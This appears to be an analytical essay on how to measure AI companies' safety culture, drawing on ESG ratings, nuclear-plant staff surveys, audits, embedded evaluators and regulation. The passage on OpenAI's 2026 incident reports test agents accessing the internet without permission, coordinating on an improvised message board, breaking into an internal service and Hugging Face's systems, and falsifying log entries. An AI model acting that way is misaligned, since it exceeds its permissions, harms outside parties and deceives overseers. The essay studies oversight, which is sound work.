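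Bastedo and Bowman (2010), in *U.S. News & World Report College Rankings*, found that published rankings influenced later peer assessments. The relationship remained after they accounted for earlier peer assessments and for changes in the colleges' quality and performance. These controls matter because highly ranked colleges would have good reputations even if administrators ignored the rankings and already knew which colleges were good.

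Rankings might still predict later peer assessments without influencing them, because statistical controls cover only measured kinds of quality. If a college improved in ways that its published figures partly missed, the ranking might reflect some of the improvement first, and administrators might notice the rest later. Showing administrators randomly altered rankings would settle this, but it would be hard to do with a well-known ranking.

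If rankings do influence later peer assessments, errors can persist. Suppose a college submits a wrong figure that moves it up the ranking. Administrators see the higher rank and rate the college slightly better the next year. When the college corrects the figure, the better peer assessments remain, so it keeps part of the rise that the error caused. Someone comparing the two years would find the ranking stable, partly because the error had persisted.

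This combines two of the three ways one record can affect two scores, because the administrators borrow from a published ranking that also shapes the college's reputation. The Future of Life Institute's index could have a similar loop, but its reviewers receive detailed evidence on nine companies, while a college administrator rates many institutions and may know very little about most of them.

### Why environmental and social ratings disagree

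Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices show that reputation and shared documents do not always have such a strong effect. Several agencies sell these ratings to investors, and all of them make extensive use of what companies publish about themselves, yet their ratings of the same companies do not agree closely.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of these agencies and found correlations between pairs of agencies ranging from 0.38 to 0.71. The researchers then sorted all the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories, which let them divide the disagreement into three parts. The table gives each part's share of the disagreement.

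| Source of disagreement | What it means | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies assess the same category with different indicators | One judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | 56% |
| Scope | Agencies include different categories | One counts lobbying and another doesn't | 38% |
| Weights | Agencies attach different importance to the same categories | One cares more about labour practices than about lobbying | 6% |

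Most of the disagreement between rating agencies comes from how they turn evidence into a score for a particular category, and very little comes from how they weight the categories. Two agencies could therefore agree entirely about what matters and still give a company quite different ratings.

Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in others, which they call a rater effect. This looks like a halo effect, though it could also come from how agencies organise their work, for instance if the same analyst assesses a company in every category. The rater effect increases disagreement between agencies because each has its own overall view of the company. A halo makes two raters agree only if they share the same general impression.

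Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) found in *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* that rating agencies disagreed more, not less, about companies that disclosed more. Such companies may also be larger or more controversial, which could explain the pattern. But it held when the researchers compared the same company over time, and when they studied new rules that forced companies to disclose.

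A plausible reason that disclosure increases disagreement is that each new document gives rating agencies more to interpret. If a company says nothing about workplace injuries, the agencies have to apply some rule for missing data. Once it publishes its injury rate, they have to decide what to compare the rate with and whether it is good. Christensen and colleagues found that agencies disagreed more about outcomes, such as injury rates, than about policies, and that disclosure increased disagreement about outcomes more than disagreement about policies.

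So shared documents do not guarantee agreement. This limits the circularity argument that gaps and errors in the public record tend to push two scores in the same direction. They can do so only if both sets of raters use the affected documents and interpret them similarly. If two culture measures agreed closely even though their makers chose indicators separately, that would at least be evidence that the record supports a clear interpretation.

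Agreement between the two agencies would not be evidence that the reading was true, but disagreement is more informative. Under the model in the previous section, a correlation of 0.38 between their ratings means that at least one agency's ratings have a validity of at most 0.62.

### What carries over to AI companies

AI safety ratings have fewer reasons to disagree than ESG ratings do. Differences in scope and measurement produced 94% of the disagreement among the ESG agencies. SaferAI developed the four indicators that the Future of Life Institute uses for safety frameworks, so for that part of the index there is little difference in scope and probably less in measurement. A new culture measure that adopted the same indicators would probably agree with both ratings, whether or not any of them was accurate.

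How closely raters agree also depends on the kind of evidence they use. The ESG agencies disagreed less about policies, which ratings of AI companies rely on heavily. The institute's and SaferAI's rankings of five AI companies had a correlation of 0.9, higher than the ESG figures. Two unrelated rankings of five companies would agree at least this closely only about 4% of the time, so the agreement probably isn't just luck. But five companies are too few to show that AI raters agree more than ESG agencies do.

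The *Fortune* studies apply less directly here because AI companies have no published safety results that resemble profits. Raters may instead form impressions from incidents, resignations, the tone of a company's leaders or the success of its models, and it isn't clear whether each of these would raise or lower their ratings. A reviewer might see commercial success as a sign of competence or haste. If reviewers differ about this, averaging their grades would remove some of the effect.

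Brown and Perry's adjustment would also fail with so few companies. A researcher using it predicts the ratings from other figures and keeps what is left over. With nine companies, five irrelevant figures would be expected to explain about 63% of the variance in the ratings by chance (five divided by eight, which is one less than the number of companies). The adjustment would then remove most of that variation whether or not the ratings contained a halo.

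Staw's experiment concerned how well people communicate and whether they are open to change. Safety culture measures cover a similar quality, which is whether staff can raise a concern and be heard. His result also applies to people inside a company. Employees who know their employer has a good reputation for safety may remember its meetings more favourably, so a staff survey doesn't automatically avoid the problem.

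The amount of evidence raters have could make a large difference. Many *Fortune* raters and college administrators probably answer quickly and from memory, while the institute's reviewers receive grading sheets and SaferAI's researchers publish a quotation for each score. The grading sheets and quotations should leave less room for a general impression, except where the evidence is a one-sentence statement that no incidents are on record.

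None of these studies tested judgements of AI companies, so they don't show how much of the agreement between ratings of those companies comes from reputation. The most direct test would be to have raters score the same evidence with and without the companies' names. Language models used as raters would need the same test, because their training data may include press coverage of the companies and earlier ratings. A model trained on a company's last grade could repeat it even if the grade isn't in the prompt.

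## Staff surveys checked against separate records

A staff survey can reach people who saw someone raise a concern but would never speak to a journalist, so it could contradict the public record. But working at a company doesn't by itself make someone an independent source. Staw's students were present when their groups worked together, and a made-up result still changed what they remembered. The best evidence on what surveys add comes from other industries, where researchers have compared employees' answers with separate records.

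### Advertised values and employees' answers

Greg Smith, a vice president at Goldman Sachs, wrote in the *New York Times* when he resigned that he saw almost nothing left of the bank's culture of integrity and doing right by clients. Anyone scoring Goldman from press coverage would probably have marked it down. Yet Goldman stayed on the Great Place to Work Institute's list of the 100 best American companies to work for, which is based partly on staff surveys. Both judgements could be right, because a bank can treat its employees well and its clients badly.

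Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) recount this dispute in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2015. They measured companies' values from their websites and from their employees to see which measure correlated with performance.

Of the large companies in the S&P 500 index, 85% advertised their values on their websites, and 70% claimed integrity or something close to it. Companies that claimed integrity had more satisfied customers, but the claim had no detectable relationship with profits, stock market value or how often they faced class actions. Guiso and colleagues suggest that many advertised values mean little because claiming them takes almost no effort.

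The data on employees' views came from the institute's surveys of 679 companies from 2007 to 2011. The institute invited a random sample of at least 400 employees at each company. About 60% responded, anonymously and directly to the institute. Employees rated the main statement, "Management's actions match its words", from 1 (almost always untrue) to 5 (almost always true).

Companies with higher ratings on this statement tended to have a higher Tobin's q, which is a company's market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets. The researchers worried about a halo effect, because employees who liked their company might agree with everything. Ratings of management's integrity and of its ethics had a correlation of 0.91. To address this, they controlled for answers to another statement that a contented employee would also endorse but that has little to do with integrity. An increase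 of one standard deviation in integrity went with an increase in Tobin's q of 0.19 standard deviations when they controlled for "This is a physically safe place to work", and 0.47 when they controlled for "I can be myself around here". The relationship between integrity and return on sales was statistically significant only with the second statement.

This is reasonable evidence that employees know something that a company's website doesn't show, but it has two weaknesses. The websites came from the S&P 500 and the surveys from companies that had applied to be on the list, so the two measures weren't tested on the same companies. Employees also know how their company's shares are doing, and may think better of managers who have made them richer. The control statements adjust for a general good mood, but not for a specific belief that successful managers must be honest.

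An earlier draft by the same economists, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), makes a more direct comparison. It found that the values companies advertised were uncorrelated with those their employees held, and even with those their managers held. This suggests that a culture measure built from published commitments, like the culture items in SaferAI's assessment, could differ greatly from one built from staff surveys. The finding alone can't show which measure is wrong.

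### Surveys and records at nuclear plants

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because the surveys were about safety and the records came from regulators and engineers. For *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear sites, 97% of those in operation. Two of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that owns the survey data.

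The researchers randomly chose about 100 people per site from staff lists and invited them by email between June and August 2010. The response rate was 48%, which gave 2,876 usable responses, or about 46 per site. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate 110 statements, such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals". The researchers dropped 50 statements, some because they repeated others, then averaged each site's answers to the remaining 60 and compared the averages with the site's records for 2010 and 2011.

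The table gives the correlations between a site's overall survey score and nine of those records. A negative correlation means sites with better scores had fewer problems. With 63 sites, correlations stronger than about −0.25 are statistically significant.

| Record | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety concerns that staff took to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36 |
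| Inspection findings with causes related to culture | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Recurring problems that the site was slow to fix | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Human error rate | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Workplace accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The correlations are moderate at best. In the strongest, −0.45, survey scores account for only 20% of the variation in chemical impurities. But 17 of the 18 correlations have the expected sign, and many of the records measure safety only roughly. A site can have several shutdowns in one year through bad luck, so even a perfect measure of culture would not predict shutdowns well.

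The records also differ in how independent they are. An inspector decides whether a fault has a cause related to culture, and may be influenced by the site's reputation. The NRC also had access to the survey data, so an inspector who had seen a low score could have looked harder for faults the following year. Reputation and survey scores are much less likely to affect the level of chemical impurities, so the correlation between impurities and the survey is the most convincing figure in the table.

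Timing allows another check. The 2010 records cover the whole year, so staff already knew about some of the shutdowns when they answered. If their answers reflected only the 2010 record and were otherwise unrelated to the 2011 record, the survey's correlation with the 2011 record would equal its correlation with the 2010 record multiplied by the correlation between the two records. It would therefore be no stronger than the 2010 correlation, because a correlation can't exceed 1.

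Six of the nine correlations are stronger in 2011, and the average goes from −0.24 to −0.29. Any one of these changes could be due to chance, and staff could have been thinking of older events that aren't in the 2010 record. Still, one would not expect this pattern if the survey only repeated that year's known problems.

Morrow and colleagues also found that answers to statements about staff members' own responsibility for safety were unrelated to most of the records. Most staff strongly agreed with these statements, which averaged 6.54 out of 7. Answers about whether colleagues promptly identify and report problems were related to many more of the records, so people seem to describe their workplace more accurately than they describe themselves.

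There are too few AI companies for a study like this. With nine companies, a correlation would have to reach 0.67 to be statistically significant. Researchers could compare teams within a company instead, or repeat a survey in one organisation. EFCOG (2023), a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, describes a contractor that surveyed its staff in 2017 and 2020 and compared the results with its performance indicators.

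### How past events influence the answers

Workplace injury researchers have studied the direction of influence more thoroughly. They usually measure safety climate, which is how employees perceive safety policies, procedures and practices. Most safety culture questionnaires measure something similar. A poor climate could lead to injuries, but an injury could also worsen those perceptions.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, combined earlier studies and separated those that counted injuries before the survey from those that counted them after. For whole groups or worksites, the correlation was −0.29 between injuries and later safety climate (ten results) and −0.24 between safety climate and later injuries (eleven results).

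One meta-analysis concluded that injuries predict safety climate better than safety climate predicts injuries. The evidence for this is weak, because the confidence intervals overlap almost completely (−0.41 to −0.10 and −0.37 to −0.07 before correction for measurement error). An earlier meta-analysis, which didn't separate individuals from groups, had found the opposite. The figures do support the existence of both relationships, so a survey that matches a company's past incidents may partly be measuring employees' memory of them.

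Some questionnaires in these studies included items on subjects other than safety culture, such as how dangerous the job is. The more such items a questionnaire had, the more strongly its scores correlated with past injuries, but the items made no significant difference to how well it predicted later ones. This is a small example of criterion contamination, because the irrelevant items improved agreement with the known record without improving prediction. The finding is based on only about ten results each for past and later injuries, so it needs confirmation.

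The equivalent mistake at an AI company would be to ask staff how worried they are about advanced AI. A company that hires many people who worry about it could get alarming answers even if its managers listen to every concern.

Staff at AI companies also read press coverage of their employers. After a prominent resignation, an engineer who never met the person who left may repeat the press's explanation in a survey, while one who sat next to that person could correct it.

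A staff survey is independent only to the extent that people answer from their own experience. Staff who are asked "Does this company take safety seriously?" may repeat its reputation. It is better to ask whether they have raised a safety concern in the past year, who responded and what changed. But few people will have raised one. If 100 employees answer and one in ten has raised a concern, the result depends on ten people. Surveying on fixed dates also helps, because answers that staff give before a news story appears can't be influenced by it.

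### Surveys of AI company staff

No AI company appears to have released a safety culture survey of its own staff. Companies may run such surveys privately, but outsiders couldn't then check whether those companies meet the Future of Life Institute's standard, which is an anonymous survey in which most staff say they can speak up. The institute's own survey doesn't provide this evidence, because the respondents are companies rather than a sample of their employees.

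The closest thing to an outside survey is an online questionnaire from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). In June 2026, AIWI was inviting staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take part. The questionnaire takes five minutes, or fifteen with an optional second part. It covers what concerns staff might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels staff use. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and plans to publish a report.

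No results appear to be public yet. Any results will be hard to generalise from because AIWI isn't surveying a random sample of each company's staff. Anyone at the six companies can take part, so there is no list of invited people from which to calculate a response rate. Respondents also don't have to name their employer.

AIWI had already interviewed current and former employees for a 2025 campaign. Its *Call on AI Companies* reports that many of them didn't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One was uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected subtle consequences, rather than dismissal, for using them. These accounts are valuable because the press rarely covers such experiences. But AIWI doesn't give the number of interviews, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity may trust their employer less than their colleagues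 do. AIWI also says that conversations gave it an "okay" impression of at least one company's system, but it doesn't name the company.

Other evidence of staff opinion is sometimes mistaken for a survey. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026, amid growing concern about the technology. But a letter attracts people who agree with it, and there is no count of those who read it and declined to sign. The letter is also better evidence of what staff think of AI than of whether their managers listen. The same is true of AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%.

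Staff knowledge also enters the public record through anonymous sources. AIWI (2026) counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously raised AI safety concerns through journalists. If the people who talk to journalists are also the most eager to answer an open survey, the survey and the press coverage could agree because they rely on the same few people, and this overlap is easy to miss.

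### Threats to a staff survey and the cost of the remedies

A company can bias a survey by choosing which results to release. Even the Great Place to Work Institute publishes only the 100 best of the about 400 companies that complete its process each year. A company that writes its own questionnaire can also leave out awkward questions.

The remedy is for an outside body to write the questions, choose the sample and commit to publishing the results before anyone answers. A partial model is the safety culture survey run by the NRC's watchdog, its Office of the Inspector General, which compared the results with rounds in 2009 and 2012. Surveys of NRC staff have produced embarrassing findings. In one, 39% of staff didn't believe they could take the truth up the chain of command, according to Lochbaum's *Chillin' at the NRC*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists. Lochbaum thought the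 results resembled those from nuclear plants whose owners the NRC had ordered to improve.

However, an outside body needs a staff list, which a company can refuse to provide. The Information reports that AI companies' initial reaction to AIWI was mixed. If only confident companies agree to take part, the published results will make the industry look better than it is.

Employees may also fear that their employer will identify them. This is a particular problem for safety teams, because a manager may be able to identify someone from their team and length of service alone. Sending answers to an outside body and withholding results for groups of fewer than, say, ten people would help. But the results would then omit a safety team of eight, whose members may know the most.

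Anonymity also makes it harder to keep impostors out. AIWI promises not to collect metadata, but on the same page it says it monitors metadata on survey completion to check that respondents are genuine. It also asks questions that only insiders should be able to answer. These checks are sensible, but the contradiction about metadata could deter a nervous employee.

Randomised response also protects respondents. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but researchers can still estimate the total. If 60% say yes to "I have kept quiet about a safety concern", about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 10% come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff have kept quiet. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question. In this example,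 researchers would need six times as many respondents to make it equally precise, and a small company may not have that many staff.

Self-selection can distort results even with a random sample, because people choose whether to reply. Suppose 48% of those invited respond, as at the nuclear sites, and 20% of them say they are afraid to speak up. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 10%, if no nonrespondents are afraid, to about 62%, if all of them are. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't narrow the range. Researchers can send reminders and check whether late respondents differ from early ones. Morrow and colleagues also asked senior managers to encourage participation, which may raise the response rate but could remind staff that their managers are interested in the answers.

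A survey of current staff also leaves out everyone who has resigned over safety, so a company could improve its score by driving its critics away. Including people who left in the past two years would correct this, but researchers would have to find them, and some may have signed agreements not to criticise the company.

Employees may give favorable answers out of loyalty or because they own shares. This can distort a ranking because staff at some companies have much more to gain than staff at others. AIWI removes much of the incentive by promising not to compare or rank companies, so employees' answers can't help or hurt their employer. But without comparisons, nobody can use the results to check a safety rating, which has to compare companies. A survey that does compare them could include statements that loyal employees would endorse but that are unrelated to safety, just as Guiso and colleagues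 used statements unrelated to integrity. Researchers would need to choose these statements before seeing the results, since the choice more than doubled one of Guiso and colleagues' estimates.

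## Evidence from inside AI companies that the public record does not contain

Staff surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to say. Incident logs, minutes and messages depend less on memory because people write them at the time, usually before they know how things will turn out. The made-up results in Staw's experiment couldn't have changed notes that a student had already taken. Outsiders can reach such records through audits, incident investigations, evaluators who work inside a company, reports to regulators, and court cases. Any of these sources could contradict the public record, but the company often decides which records outsiders get and what they may publish.

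### What auditors would need to see

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors check leading AI companies' safety and security claims using information the companies don't publish. The audits would cover whole companies, including how they make safety decisions, not only their released models. Depending on its purpose, an audit could draw on the internal workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews.

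Governance records and interviews would reveal the most about culture. Meeting minutes might show that a safety team asked for more time before a launch and that managers refused. Interviews could then establish whether anyone on the team suffered for asking. An auditor could also use computing records to check whether safety researchers received the computing power that a company had promised them.

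How much an audit proves depends on how much the auditors have to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | What auditors can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
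| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions for granted and examine the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Today's best audits are therefore at AAL-1, the level where auditors depend most on the company. They can still be useful, since an auditor who reads a year of incident reports may find problems that nobody thought to hide. But a clean result means little if the company set out to mislead the auditors.

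Auditors can also depend on the company they audit for money. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, to work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They expect auditors to give full reports to boards and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. A culture measure would have to use the public version, which might leave out the interviews.

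The proposal has 48 authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and of SaferAI, which rates companies. The Future of Life Institute's evidence on OpenAI includes Brundage's own departure from the company. In such a small field, an auditor will probably know a company's reputation and its safety ratings before the audit starts. Access to documents doesn't remove the halo effect, although the auditor can check the company's reputation against them.

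### Missed warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August and summarized it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The parts most useful for understanding safety culture describe how people at OpenAI handled warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

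On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had compromised an internal service. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for this response weren't aware of the message board. Agents got into Hugging Face's systems four days after testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

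In July, the press reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. A culture measure built from that month's coverage would have missed that a team had noticed trouble about six weeks earlier, and that staff had considered stopping a test and decided against it.

If the team reported what it saw in May and nobody responded, OpenAI has a problem listening to its staff. If the team didn't report it, its members may have been afraid to, or may have thought it unimportant. In its summary, OpenAI acknowledges weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, but it doesn't make clear which of these happened. A few interviews could probably establish that.

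OpenAI's two accounts also differ in tone. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary that they "should have". Only the second wording admits a fault. A rater who scores leaders on their candour could give OpenAI a different score depending on which document she read.

OpenAI had little reason to invent missed warnings, so its report is good evidence that they happened, but much weaker evidence that there were no others. OpenAI says it brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but OpenAI decided what to include in the report.

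The company has also promised to respond differently to the most severe alerts. Staff who receive one should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a policy, like those Stelling and colleagues scored. To learn about the company's safety culture, someone would have to check how often staff paused the activity after the next fifty alerts, and whether managers complained when they did.

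### What the outside investigators could examine

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. They reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

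However, the investigation was about the agents. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, such as which models were involved, what instructions the agents had received and whether the agents tried to conceal what they did. None was about decisions by OpenAI's staff. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for improvement were out of scope. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded what the internal team saw in May.

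METR's investigation was independent, but the evidence about missed warnings comes from OpenAI. METR states that it didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was out of scope. A reader who sees both reports could easily assume, wrongly, that METR had confirmed the whole story.

The investigators started with about 285 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 records chosen by a simpler search. They then took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to a record. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

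That method checks whether a company has handed over everything, and it would also work for safety culture. An auditor could ask a random sample of employees about concerns they had raised, then see how many appear in the company's log. If half were missing, the log would be a poor guide to how the company treats concerns.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators need to be able to run all the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR interviewed staff and got most of the records. It couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too, and it didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

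OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a broad description of the scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The need to keep companies' goodwill is harder to account for than money. METR says frankly that it was aware its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it got the facts wrong. The same pressure could do more damage in an assessment of culture, because deciding whether managers "listen" takes more judgement than counting how many agents joined an attack.

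The investigators also relied on an OpenAI model for analysis. There was too much material for them to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and warns that the model's summaries may be too charitable.

Redwood Research published the joint report on its own site under the same title, so someone searching for evidence on the incident will find reports from three organisations but only two accounts. The two accounts are not fully independent and could share errors, because OpenAI drew partly on METR's work for its own account and METR's data came from OpenAI.

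Even so, the second account added METR's finding that about 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that no falsification attempt that it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements may be true if they refer to different logs, but a reader with only OpenAI's report might not have known to ask which logs OpenAI meant.

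Incident investigations are also biased because they follow incidents people know about. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in when METR was called in. A company whose staff ignore warnings but happen to avoid an incident will have no investigation, and a rater could mistake this for a good record.

### Evaluators who work inside a company

An evaluator who works inside a company for months could see how it treats warnings that don't lead to an attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement on the grounds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. Tests of a finished model can't show how a company responds when staff notice something worrying. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work, but the argument seems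 right.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have begun, on rather different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, describes pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

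The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as reported in Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, with Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI. Each team has six people.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Levels of risk, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice |
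| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves staff in advance, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else who approaches it |
| Main exclusions | Customer data, communications with lawyers, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed scope, and OpenAI's internal Slack messages |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable |

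METR's terms at Anthropic allow for findings about culture, since "company practices" could include what happens to someone who objects to a launch. But METR may not write about this, because its main task is to assess risk. The other OpenAI pilots are also about models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

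In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes Apollo Research's explanation that under its agreement it can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This condition matters a great deal for evidence about culture. If an engineer tells an evaluator that her manager told her to stop raising a concern, and there is no written record, readers will learn of this only if OpenAI agrees to confirm it.

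If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Such disclosure is a partial remedy, since readers would at least know that something was missing. A rater could note the refusal, though it would be unfair to assume that every refusal hides bad news.

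Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. That is better than a ban, but it won't reassure employees who want to complain about the company, because the company must know about the conversation.

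Employees also had a recent reason to be careful. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this.

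Outsiders can't tell who is right. If Balesni and Korbak are, the dismissals are direct evidence about safety culture, and the dismissals may also have made the evaluators' interviews less informative. Even if OpenAI is right, staff who believe the two men may keep quiet. Evaluators should therefore not treat a lack of complaints during the pilots as a good sign.

### Reports to regulators

A regulator can require a company to disclose information it would not give a journalist. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Large developers must also summarize for the office how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

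The law protects employees who work on serious risks when they report a danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and inform officers and directors about reports at least every three months. If companies comply, they will create the records that a culture measure needs. An auditor could use them to see how many concerns staff raised, how long each took to resolve and whether the replies were serious.

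Outsiders won't see most of this because the law exempts the reports from public records requests. From 2027 the state is due to publish annual summaries, but these will combine companies and remove names. A summary might show that concerns are becoming more common across the industry, but nobody could use it to check whether Anthropic deserves a better grade than xAI. Morrow and colleagues could use nuclear staff's reports to the regulator only because they had figures for each site.

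Even with figures for each company, a high number of reports would be ambiguous, because staff may report more when they trust the system. A high number of known incidents is similarly ambiguous.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine them for incorrect or misleading answers. The Future of Life Institute has no such power over companies that answer its survey. But the Commission must not disclose confidential business information, so raters may never learn much of what it knows about a company.

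Reporting requirements may also have gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI used that model only internally. Decisions about such models are among the most informative about a company's safety culture, because customers don't see them.

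Illinois's SB 315 provides for mandatory annual audits, but only from 2028, so there are no results to use yet. In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and a company could meet that wording by hiring someone who tests a model but doesn't examine how the company's staff treat safety. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI already presents its pilots as supporting its commitments under the accord.

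As of December 2026, reports under SB 53, the Commission's powers and the first evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI all exist, but there are no regular audits of company culture with published results that readers could compare across companies.

### Court records

Courts can obtain documents that a company refuses to share, because each side in a case can demand relevant records from the other and question witnesses under oath. In October 2025, for example, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the board's independent directors before they removed Altman in 2023. Outsiders had spent almost two years guessing at the reasons for the removal.

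Sutskever also said that most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. His memo and her account were therefore not independent sources, although both came from senior people inside the company. A researcher who counts internal documents needs to ask where their writers got their information, as she would with newspaper articles.

Court records are also selective, because lawyers look for documents that help their side. A plaintiff will present the one email in which a manager dismissed a warning and leave out the thirty in which managers took warnings seriously. The defendant can present those thirty, but only if the case gets that far. Judges can also seal documents, and a settlement may end a case before the evidence becomes public.

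In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accused OpenAI of an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. These allegations could lead to excellent evidence if the court obtains internal messages about the incidents. But a rater who marks OpenAI down because of the lawsuit alone would be relying on the attorney general's interpretation of events, some of which the rater has probably already counted.

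### When a company chooses the auditor or the questions

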